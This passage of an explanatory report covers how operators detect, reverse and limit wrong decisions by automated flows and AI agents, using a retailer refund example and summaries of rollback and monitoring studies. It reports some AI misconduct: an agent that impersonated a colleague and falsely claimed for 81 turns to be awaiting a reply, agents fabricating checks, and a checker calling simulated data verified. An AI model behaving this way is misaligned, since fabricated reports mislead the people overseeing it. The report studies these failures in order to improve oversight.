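The system shouldn't automatically undo the compensations that worked. The stock count of 7 is right whether or not the customer pays. The points are more debatable because the customer now has both the $40 and the points for the purchase, so the store might hold the points back until the money arrives. The decision record would then show a corrected stock count, points on hold, and $40 outstanding, details that a single status such as "reversed" or "failed" would hide.

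### Rewind, repair, replay

Compensation requires someone to write a reversal for each kind of action. Brown and Patterson's undo tool for e-mail administrators avoids most of that work with a method they call "rewind, repair, replay".

The log that the tool replays must record what people asked for, such as moving a message to a folder, as well as the data that resulted. The repaired system can then process those requests again and may produce different results, whereas replaying the old data would only reproduce the old mistake.

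At the retailer, the three stages would go as follows:

- **Rewind** to nine o'clock on Monday. The stock count is 12 and the customer has 300 points.
- **Repair** the refund rule, so that it requires a warehouse receipt.
- **Replay** the log. The flow refuses the refund, so the stock count and the points don't change. Five customers buy sweaters, which leaves 7. The customer spends 200 points, which leaves 100.

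These are the correct figures, the sales are intact, and nobody had to write a compensation for stock or points.

But the rewind covers only the retailer's own systems. In the replayed history the store refused the refund, but in reality the customer has $40 and an e-mail confirming it. The software has to compare the two histories and find every payment, parcel and message that no longer matches, and each mismatch still needs a compensation. It also has to keep the replay from acting outside those systems, or the store will ship the five sweaters again.

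Replay can even reject legitimate later work. Suppose the store sold the thirteenth sweater on Tuesday, which existed only in the count. On replay there are only 12, so the system refuses an order the customer has already paid for. No replay setting can make both the corrected stock count and the customer's confirmation true. The store has to get another sweater, or apologize and refund the customer.

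If an AI agent's model decides every case again during the replay, some of its answers may change even where Monday's decision was right, because a model's output varies from run to run. Because of this variation, Guo and colleagues recorded their agent's tool calls and replayed the recordings when they compared the speed of different systems. The retailer could likewise replay the recorded decision wherever the corrected rule makes no difference, and have the model decide only the remaining cases again.

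Rewinding is needlessly complex for 300 refunds that an operator can find with one search. It makes more sense when a mistake has spread so far that nobody can list the affected items, such as when a faulty filter has sorted everybody's mail for a week.

### What recovery experiments did to later work

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi tested how simple undo procedures treat later work. In the file tests, an agent edited a text, in some cases a colleague then edited it too, and one of three procedures tried to remove the agent's edit. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second, a guard, did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise deferred, leaving the file for a person to handle. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved copy to tell the agent's changes from the colleague's and tried to remove only the agent's.

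| Colleague's later edit | Whole file restored | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| Separate paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Deferred | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Same line | Colleague's work erased | Deferred | Deferred |

Each cell represents four files, which all gave the same result. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any. The guard never erased anything, but it left the agent's mistake in place in those eight cases. The merge undid the mistake and kept the colleague's work in four of them.

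A merge that runs without a conflict can still produce nonsense, which this experiment wasn't designed to detect. If an agent wrongly changes a price in one paragraph and a colleague uses the new price to calculate a discount in another, the merge removes the wrong price but keeps the wrong discount. This is again the problem of dependent actions, which comparing lines of text can't solve.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program, through 16 scenarios. With Git, they tried to undo a commit (a saved version of a project) using a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back by one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked for an ordinary commit. It failed in two other situations:

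- When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset brought back the history and the files but not Git's own notes that a merge was in progress.
- When a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk.

The error with the colleague's commit happened because the instruction meant "undo the latest commit" when the target was a specific one. A dashboard button that undoes the last action would have the same flaw whenever someone else has acted since. The dashboard should identify the decision to undo by its number. In the experiment, a guard first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest. It wasn't, so the guard deferred the undo and kept the colleague's commit.

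In one case from the SQLite results, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. This returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the new row. A test that compares only the database before the agent's change and after the undo would count this as a success. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a check has to measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether later work has survived.

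Deleting a table with automatic row numbering also left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created for the numbering. The leftover table is probably harmless, but it means the restoration wasn't exact.

The database's own rollback command could not restore changed rows, because the tool had already committed the update and no transaction was open. A conditional command that used the saved values restored the agent's row when nobody else had changed anything and when somebody had edited a different row. If somebody had since edited the same row, the command matched no rows and the later value stayed.

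All of these were small, prepared cases. Each Git and SQLite scenario had two versions, and a complete repeat confirmed both. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to expose particular weaknesses, so a company can't use the results to estimate how often reversals will destroy later work. The later edits were finished before the undo began, so the experiments don't cover edits made while a reversal is running. They are still strong evidence against restoring a whole file or table without checking it first, since a single counterexample would be enough to show the risk.

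A company can estimate in advance how much work a guard will create. If 60 of the retailer's 300 refunds involve accounts that somebody has since edited, and each takes ten minutes to sort out, the deferred cases will take ten hours. For stock and points, applying correcting amounts avoids most of this work.

### What agent systems actually reverse

Several recent systems are meant to provide rollback for AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the agent returns to an earlier checkpoint and compensating actions, where available, address effects that have already happened. The systems differ considerably in which effects they can address.

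SagaLLM applies the saga to groups of AI agents. Chang and Geng explain the design with a trip to Berlin and Cologne, in which a failed flight booking triggers the cancellation of the hotel and the train. Their experiments instead gave language models scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family to a Thanksgiving dinner by six, and then disrupted the plan with a late flight or a traffic jam. SagaLLM responded by canceling and rebuilding entries in a schedule, and no test canceled a real booking or recovered a payment.

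SagaLLM describes a failure that is still relevant to a dashboard. In a puzzle about a wedding, a driver named Pat had reached the airport by 12:40. After a traffic alert at 1:00, the model DeepSeek R1 rewrote this completed trip, producing a new plan in which Pat left for the airport just after 1:00. SagaLLM's remedy is a log of completed actions that the planning model can't alter. A model that proposes reversals at the retailer should likewise work from the decision records, not from its own account of what it did.

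The comparison with other models is fairly weak evidence because it consists of individual schedules, without success rates over many runs. Chang and Geng also write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but their own table shows a GPT-o1 plan that gets everyone to the wedding in time.

STRATUS, a system that repairs failures in cloud services, can reverse the changes it makes to running software (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The services run on Kubernetes, a platform for managing programs across many machines. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS saves the current state and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score ends up higher than before, STRATUS undoes the changes. In one example, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and undoing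 the change returns it to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The undo made a large difference in their tests. Using GPT-4o on 13 repair problems, STRATUS solved:

- 9 (69.2%) when it could undo a failed attempt and try again,
- 3 (23.1%) when it could try again but had to start from whatever the failed attempt had left behind, and
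- 2 (15.4%) when it had only one attempt.

Retrying alone solved one more problem than a single attempt did, and retrying from a clean state solved seven more. With 13 problems the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9 problems solved and 3 is hard to put down to chance alone. The explanation is also plausible, since a failed repair can leave the system in a worse condition than the original fault did. The full version took about 14 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

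On another benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight problems it restarted the failing components one by one, which worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart, whereas a wrong setting in a real system usually persists. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, accordingly lists STRATUS's results as benchmark evidence, separately from agents whose operators report using them in production.

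STRATUS avoids the problem of later work by letting only one of its agents change the system at a time and undoing a failed repair within minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't handle other writers and that undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on the outside world. The retailer can't use this approach because it can't stop everyone else from changing its orders from Monday to Wednesday.

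Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, covers the widest range of the three. It combines snapshots of the agent's own files and running programs with compensating actions for remote services. When a user or the agent asks for a rollback, the system applies the compensations in reverse order and then restores the local snapshot. A report on the agent's disk, for example, then agrees again with the database it describes. In the paper's comparison of nine earlier systems, those that snapshot an agent's isolated workspace don't roll back remote services, and those that can compensate for remote effects don't restore running programs.

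After a rollback, Planarian leaves the agent's conversation as it is and adds a notice that the environment has returned to an earlier state, along with an account of what happened in previous attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) rewinds the agent's context but keeps information from earlier attempts in a separate memory. Both approaches give the agent some chance of avoiding the same mistake.

For remote services, however, the working prototype handles only SQL database commands. It rejects requests that it can't make reversible, and it has no method for card payments or e-mails. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works with. If someone does, restoring saved rows could erase their edits, as restoring whole files did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

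The tests of Planarian mostly measured speed. On 50 database tasks, saving the state after every request and rolling back added about 3% to the total time, which suggests that keeping a record for every change needn't slow an agent down much. The most striking result was in the video game Mario, where an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying got much further and scored 15 times as high. Because a game has no other customers, this result is little evidence of how well rollback would work for the retailer's orders.

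None of the three has shown that it can undo a decision that other people have been building on for days. Rollback of any kind is rare in this research. *Always-On Agents* counts it in 27 of 435 works. That count combines different kinds of rollback, so the share that can reverse actions in outside systems is probably smaller still. But the 435 works include benchmarks and older theoretical papers that don't need an undo function, so the share among working agent systems may be higher.

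## How do operators find out that a decision was wrong?

An operator can reverse a decision only after somebody finds out that it was wrong, and the retailer found out partly by luck, when a clerk happened to compare its refunds with the parcels in the warehouse. A company that depends on reversal needs more reliable sources than that. Five are common:

| Source | How it could expose the label problem | What it tends to miss |
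|---|---|---|
| Random samples | A reviewer checks 300 of the day's refunds against the warehouse log | Rare errors, and errors that don't show in the reviewer's evidence |
| Shifts in totals | Refunds without a matching parcel jump from 5 a day to 105 | Errors that were there from the start, are too few to stand out, or cancel each other |
| Later outcomes | A program lists the parcels still missing after a few days | Decisions whose outcome nobody observes, including most refusals |
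| Complaints and appeals | They probably wouldn't, since the customers got money | Errors in the customer's favor, and wrong refusals that nobody contests |
| Automated monitors | A second program or AI model asks for a warehouse receipt in each case | Errors that rest on a false record or on an assumption the monitor shares |

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a company reviews *n* decisions chosen at random. Let *p* be the error rate and *r* the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer recognizes as wrong. Each reviewed decision then has a probability of *rp* of being both wrong and caught. The chance that all *n* reviews turn up nothing is (1 − *rp*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

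1 − (1 − *rp*)ⁿ

Veterinarians use the same calculation to decide whether a herd is infected. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs Based on Serological Monitoring Results* multiplies the true share of infected pigs by the share of infections that the test detects, and uses the result to find the chance of at least one positive result, or at least two, among 36 blood samples.

The second threshold matters at the retailer too, because a reviewer may dismiss a single wrong refund as a one-off. With a sample of 300, the chances are:

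| Error rate *p* | Catch rate *r* | At least one error found | At least two found | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 95% | 80% | about 300 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 78% | 44% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 26% | 4% | about 3,000 |

The formula assumes that each draw is independent, but the store draws from 10,000 refunds and never picks the same one twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the exact formula for this kind of sampling. Using it here changes the 95% by less than half a percentage point.

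A sample of 300 contains, on average, only 3 of the day's 100 wrong refunds. To find the other 97, the operator has to work out what the three have in common and search the decision records for it. In this case, all three were issued on the basis of a printed label, without a warehouse receipt, so one search finds the rest. If the 100 errors had unrelated causes, the search would find nothing more, and the sample would mainly be useful for estimating the error rate. That estimate is rough, because three errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 290 wrong refunds a day.

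A company that draws a new sample every day has more chances to find an error. If 0.1% of decisions are wrong and reviews catch every error in the samples, the probability of having found at least one reaches 95% after ten days. By then, the company has paid about 100 wrong refunds.

Reviewers are much more likely to find errors if they know where to look. Suppose 1,000 of the day's refunds are based only on a label, and these include all 100 wrong ones. The error rate in that group is 10%, so a random sample of 30 from it has a 96% chance of containing an error. But somebody has to suspect the labels first, so the store should keep part of its sample random across all refunds to catch problems nobody has thought of.

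### Why reviewers miss errors

How many wrong decisions a reviewer catches depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only the printed label would pass all 100 wrong refunds, and checking a larger sample wouldn't help. Two days later, with the warehouse log open, the same reviewer would catch nearly all of them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and therefore need to supervise agents while they run. The premise fits the retailer's case, but the conclusion doesn't, because somebody watching the agent live on Monday would have seen the same convincing label.

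Operators' attention is also limited. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who oversee automated factories and aircraft. Citing earlier experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who have to click "checked" 300 times on a dashboard can likewise do so without taking in the decisions.

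The half-hour limit comes from watching a live display. A reviewer who works through a list at their own pace probably does better, but recent experiments with AI suggest that such reviewers also miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

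With a catch rate of 39%, the retailer's sample of 300 would have a 69% chance of exposing an error. The real chance could be lower, because reviewers may catch fewer errors after a run of correct decisions. Each round of the study also included a task in which the checks failed visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The 9% is very uncertain because those 11 tasks came from just six people. But at the retailer, a wrong refund follows about 99 correct ones on average, far more than the single correct task in the study.

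Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers resolved 57%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were almost equally confident in both cases. A company therefore can't learn what share of errors its reviewers catch by asking them how sure they are, and has to test them on cases whose answers it already knows.

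The catch rate may also fall as the flow improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images in which a simulated model had drawn boxes around possible targets. When the model was more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box drawn around the wrong thing. If the same happened with a rollback dashboard, errors would be less likely to be detected, because the chance of detection depends on the product of *r* and *p*, and both would be shrinking.

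### Shifts in totals

Reviewers can also handle individual cases fairly well and still not notice that the whole system is failing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers said the system was 96% accurate, then lowered its real accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

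Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned a decline without prompting, and 37.5% said they had noticed one when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this didn't help even in the last block, where the AI's advice was wrong every time. That group scored 52% in the block, and the other group scored 65%.

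The physicians' answers nevertheless contained a clear warning. All the advice in the last block was wrong and they were right 58% of the time, so they must have rejected 58% of it, compared with at most 29% in the first block. A program that counted rejections would have shown the change, although hardly any of the physicians noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools that track such shifts, including those within subgroups of patients.

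The choice of subgroup strongly affects whether operators notice a problem. Suppose the label problem raises the retailer's refunds from 9,900 a day to 10,000. Nobody would notice, because the daily total varies by about 100 either way by chance. But if refunds without a matching parcel normally number 5 a day, a rise to 105 is unmistakable. The retailer can see this rise only if it counts those refunds separately, and for most software problems it can't know in advance which count to keep.

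Operators can best find some errors by looking at totals. If a flow refuses slightly more customers from one district than it should, each refusal may look defensible, and only a comparison between districts shows that something is wrong. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues make a similar distinction for software that matches applicants to jobs. They list long-term discrimination as an aggregate risk, separate from the risk of a bad individual match, and want dashboards that combine aggregate and individual data.

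A total, such as the number of refunds, can't reveal an error that has been there since the first day, because the normal level already includes it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a new rule wrongly refunds 50 customers and wrongly refuses 50 others, the total stays the same.

### Later outcomes and the detection lag

The most thorough check on the label problem is to compare every refund with the warehouse log. A program can do this for all 10,000 refunds overnight, and it finds all 100 errors instead of three.

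The drawback is that operators have to wait for evidence. If honest customers' parcels take up to two days to arrive, a missing parcel is only weak evidence of an error until two days have passed. The detection lag is therefore the time until evidence of the error exists plus the time until somebody looks at it. More reviewers or faster software can shorten only the second part. At the retailer, nearly the whole lag was the two-day wait for parcels, so hiring ten more clerks would have shortened it by only a few hours.

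Companies never learn the outcomes of some automated decisions. A store won't discover that it refunded a worn coat if nobody opens the returned box, or that an e-mail misled a customer if nobody reports it. Wrong refusals are even harder to detect. If the system wrongly tells a customer that a sweater isn't eligible for return, the customer keeps it, and the warehouse log looks the same as if the refusal had been correct. The store could accept a random sample of the returns it would otherwise refuse and inspect the items. That is affordable for a $40 sweater, but a bank would be more reluctant to lend to rejected applicants as an experiment.

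### Complaints, appeals and refusals that nobody contests

Complaints take operators little work because the affected people do the checking, and they often know things the company doesn't. But complaints come almost entirely from people who lost out, and none of the 300 customers who received a wrong refund wrote in to return the money.

Many people who lose out also stay silent. The best figures come from American health insurance, although they cover decisions by staff as well as by software. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organization KFF, insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Patients may appeal so rarely partly because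 they don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Patients in Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled Americans) appealed more often, and succeeded far more often, when their plan refused to approve a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* counts 4.1 million denied requests. Only 11.5% led to an appeal, but 80.7% of those appeals overturned the denial. MedCity News (2026), citing newer KFF figures, reports that 67% of appeals in these plans succeeded in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the federal marketplace.

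Appeals data alone can't show whether a few of the unappealed denials were wrong or millions were. Applying the appeal success rate to them would give another 2.9 million wrong denials for 2024, but patients and doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the true number smaller. A successful appeal also doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong, since the doctor may have added a missing document.

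Someone has to review refusals that nobody contested to find out whether they were wrong. In American unemployment insurance, state agencies draw weekly random samples of both paid and denied claims, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2023). NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief by a workers' rights organization, adds that participation is mandatory and that the department wants to find system-wide problems so that fixing them prevents later errors. The program was still running in December 2025, when the department sent the states instructions in *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025).

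The separate sample of denials is important because a general sample may include too few of them. If the retailer denies 500 requests a day in addition to the 10,000 it grants, and 5% of the denials are wrong, a sample of 300 from all decisions would include about 14 denials. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes would have only about a 50% chance of finding a wrong one. A separate sample of 60 denials raises that chance to about 95%.

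### When the system under review writes the record

All these checks can fail if the evidence comes from the flow itself. Suppose the flow reads the printed label and writes "parcel returned: yes" in the decision record. A reviewer who checks one refund, or a program that checks all 10,000, will find that the refund matches the record even if the parcel never came back. The entry is useful only if the record also gives its source, so that the reviewer can tell a warehouse scan from the flow's own conclusion.

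AI agents make wrong decisions harder to detect because they can write a fluent account of something that never happened. Wang et al. describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location over the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report sounded reasonable. Anyone who looked could have seen the renamed account, but the agent didn't check it.

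A study published in November 2026 examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. In 25 runs, the original fault was a fabrication, such as an agent reporting a lookup or check it had never performed. In the 88 runs where the study measured timing, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically appeared after another 67% of the run.

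In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. In one of these, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept relying on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

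Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a policy, such as the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. The retailer would likewise repeat its error if it reversed 300 refunds and restarted the flow with the old rule about labels.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether human annotators would agree. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the fault with the step that human labelers had earlier marked as decisive, and the two were at most one step apart in 52 of 88 runs. A more serious limit is that all 95 runs failed, so the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and fixed it. It is therefore unsurprising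 that no response in the sample worked. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot contradictory evidence more easily. The 72% therefore shows that logs often contain usable evidence, but does not measure how often a monitor would find it in time.

Without relying on the annotation, a plain text search of 58 runs from one system found 25 in which the AI provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In each case, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An operator who read only the answers couldn't have told these failures from ordinary mistakes.

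### Can AI models find the errors?

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence would have found the error in 70 of the 95 runs, but they didn't run such a model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, notes that a related idea, workflows that check themselves, remains hard to build well.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, published a direct test in October 2026. It takes place in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where AI agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent failed and would rarely have succeeded on another try. They then tested whether 13 models, including two that had produced some of the failures, could diagnose each one, using a replay:

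1. The diagnosing model reads the whole run and learns that it failed, but not why.
2. It names one step and one replacement action.
3. The software restores the simulated company to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
4. The original agent continues alone, five times over, and a program checks whether it completes the task.
5. As a placebo, the software replays the agent's original action at the same step, also five times.

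The score is the success rate after the correction minus the success rate after the placebo. Subtracting the placebo rate matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When the software restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, which is the difference between the agent's success rate after the model's corrections (55.8% of continuations) and after the placebo (4.5%). The margin of error is more than ten points either way, and none of the differences between the 13 models is statistically reliable. All 13 models failed to correct the same five failures.

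A wrong diagnosis can also do damage. In one run, the agent had sent a customer a faulty e-mail about compensation. Nine models replaced the e-mail. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations for seven of those models, and in four of five for each of the other two. Another model instead changed the amount of an earlier refund, and the agent failed in all five continuations. With the placebo at that same step, it had succeeded in three.

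These scores concern diagnosis after somebody has already discovered the failure. The researchers also ran a live test, in which a supervising model saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. It didn't know which runs would fail, and 25 successful runs were mixed in with the 62 failures. Four models took both tests on the same failures:

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision | Difference |
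|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. It often stepped in early and made the agent look something up, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The results are a good reason to test a monitor in the job it will do, since a model that explains failures well may be worse at preventing them. They don't establish that this pattern is common, because only one of the four cases is clear.

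The live test was also much easier than the retailer's problem in one respect, because 71% of its runs were heading for failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with one of the two best live scores, intervened in all 62 failing runs and in 3 of the 25 successful ones. If it did equally well on a day's 10,000 refunds, it would flag all 100 wrong ones along with about 1,190 correct ones. The 12% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on only three cases, but even a 4% rate would produce nearly 400 false alarms a day, and reviewers who keep opening correct refunds are likely to start missing the wrong ones.

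## How can losses be limited before an error is noticed?

Wrong decisions keep taking effect until somebody notices the error and stops the flow. The damage by then, the exposure, depends on three quantities:

exposure = decision rate × error rate × detection lag

Multiplying the number of errors by the average loss per error gives the exposure in money. Suppose the retailer introduces a refund rule with a fault that makes 20% of refunds wrong, and staff take six hours to notice. At 10,000 refunds a day, the retailer grants 2,500 in that time. Of these, 500 are wrong, and at an average of $40 each, the retailer loses $20,000. If the retailer had first applied the rule to 5% of cases, it would have affected only 125 refunds. Of those, 25 would have been wrong, for a loss of $1,000.

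The formula assumes that the operator stops the flow as soon as somebody finds the error. Each hour of discussion before the stop adds about 83 wrong refunds, or $3,300, to the store's losses.

A company can limit its exposure in several ways, all of which cost something:

| Limit | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial release to a small share of cases | Decisions made under an untested rule | Improvements reach most customers later |
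| Caps on value and volume | Loss per error, and total loss | The flow halts on unusually busy days |
| Restricted permissions | The kinds of error the agent can make | The agent can do less useful work |
| Automatic stop | Time between the first errors and the stop | False alarms |
| Holding period | Wrong decisions that have an outside effect | Everybody waits, including honest customers |

### Trial releases

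Engineers call a trial release a canary release. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The small share of traffic protects customers, but it also makes the fault easy to miss, because a monitor covering all the traffic may not distinguish that 1% from ordinary errors. The chapter therefore recommends measuring the new version separately and comparing it with the old version over the same period. Comparing the days before and after a Monday release would confuse the effect of the new version with the difference between weekends and weekdays.

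Without a separate count, the trial might not reduce the retailer's losses. Google assumes that engineers detect a fault about as quickly in a trial as in a full release, but a smaller number of wrong refunds could take longer to notice. If the rule handled 5% of cases and nobody noticed the errors for five days, it would issue 500 wrong refunds, as many as a full release would issue in six hours.

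Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, releases changes in many stages. Its engineer Clare Liguori described the procedure as of June 2020 in an article that AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the American standards agency NIST. In each region or data-center zone, the new version first runs on one machine or a similarly small unit, which typically serves at most 10% of requests. The release system then waits at least an hour. It also waits at least 12 hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group. It may also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 of a particular kind, because an hour with few requests is poor evidence that a new version works.

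A change typically takes four or five business days to reach every region. The same delay applies to corrections, so senior engineers can approve a faster release of an urgent fix.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, now releases most changes to its settings in steps. It adopted this practice after two large failures, both of which followed changes that reached the whole network almost instantly (InfoQ, 2026). The outage on November 18, 2025 lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the one on December 5 affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. One of Cloudflare's systems starts with customers on the free plan, which limits the commercial damage but exposes those customers to more than their share of the faults. The retailer could likewise start with its cheapest orders, but it would then learn nothing about faults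 that affect only expensive ones. Starting with a random 5% of orders would be fairer and more informative.

Changing the wording of an AI agent's prompt can matter as much as changing a rule. AWS recommends staged releases for an agent's prompts, tool permissions and decision boundaries as well as its code. Another AWS guide, *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, requires only automated tests for minor prompt edits that can't materially change the agent's behavior. Nobody can be sure in advance that an edit to a language model's prompt won't do so, so the retailer would do well to try these edits on a few cases too.

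### Why short trials miss slow and rare errors

A short trial is good at finding frequent errors that show up quickly. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says that the sample is large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but too small for subtle comparisons. If a rule goes wrong in one case in 1,000, a trial with 125 refunds has a 12% chance of including at least one error. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 refunds, which would take six days to collect if the trial covers 5% of cases.

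Slow errors are even harder to catch. If the new rule pays for parcels that never arrive, a six-hour trial will show no problem, because the evidence takes about two days to appear. Google advises that when a system processes work slowly, a trial should last at least as long as the system takes to process one piece of work. A two-day trial on 5% of cases would expose the store to 200 wrong refunds ($8,000), compared with 4,000 ($160,000) for a full release over the same period.

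Errors in long agent tasks also tend to surface late, a pattern Wang and colleagues cite from 1,794 coding-agent runs. A trial that checks only the first steps would therefore pass many faulty runs.

Even for ordinary software, trials prevent only some failures. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that trial releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. The estimate is not neutral, because Davidovich works at Waze and Chamley at Google, which helped build the release software they describe.

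### Caps and damage confinement

A trial release protects only against faults that come with a change, while a cap limits losses from any fault that pushes an amount or a count above normal. Suppose the retailer's payment software breaks and pays every refund ten times over. The store normally refunds $400,000 a day, or about $16,700 an hour. A daily cap of $400,000 would stop refunds after 2.4 hours, with a loss of $360,000. An hourly cap of $25,000 would stop them after nine minutes, with a loss of $22,500, provided refunds stay off until a person restarts them.

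The hourly cap is much safer, but it also halts refunds whenever honest customers return 50% more than usual, as they might in the week after Christmas. Neither cap would stop the faulty rule from the first example, because under that rule the store pays the normal number of refunds, 2,500 in six hours, but to the wrong people.

Permissions limit the kinds of harm an agent can do. Patil and colleagues call this "damage confinement" and propose it for actions that can't be undone. They would have users decide how much risk they can tolerate for each service. A user might accept that an assistant will sometimes send a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to give it access to a bank account. Someone who worries about misdirected e-mail can let the assistant read messages but not send them.

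The GoEx prototype uses a crude method to limit which credentials an agent receives. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent credentials for that service only. If the user asks for a Slack message, the agent gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank account. Developers can substitute a better method, and probably should, because a simple word search could also give the agent access to the bank account if the user asks it to tell a friend on Slack about a trip to the bank.

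A more basic weakness of restricting access is that an agent can still misuse the services it is allowed to use. An agent asked to e-mail the user's boss needs permission to send e-mail, and with that permission it can send a sensitive message to the wrong person. Similarly, the retailer's refund agent has to be able to pay refunds. Denying it access to payroll keeps it from causing a payroll disaster but doesn't prevent wrong refunds, so the store also needs caps on the refunds it can pay.

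### Automatic stops

Without a built-in stop, an agent caught in a loop runs until it reaches a time limit or "someone notices the bill", according to AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations*. When losses mount within minutes, as they did after the trading firm Knight Capital's failed software deployment in 2012, even a person who is watching may react too slowly.

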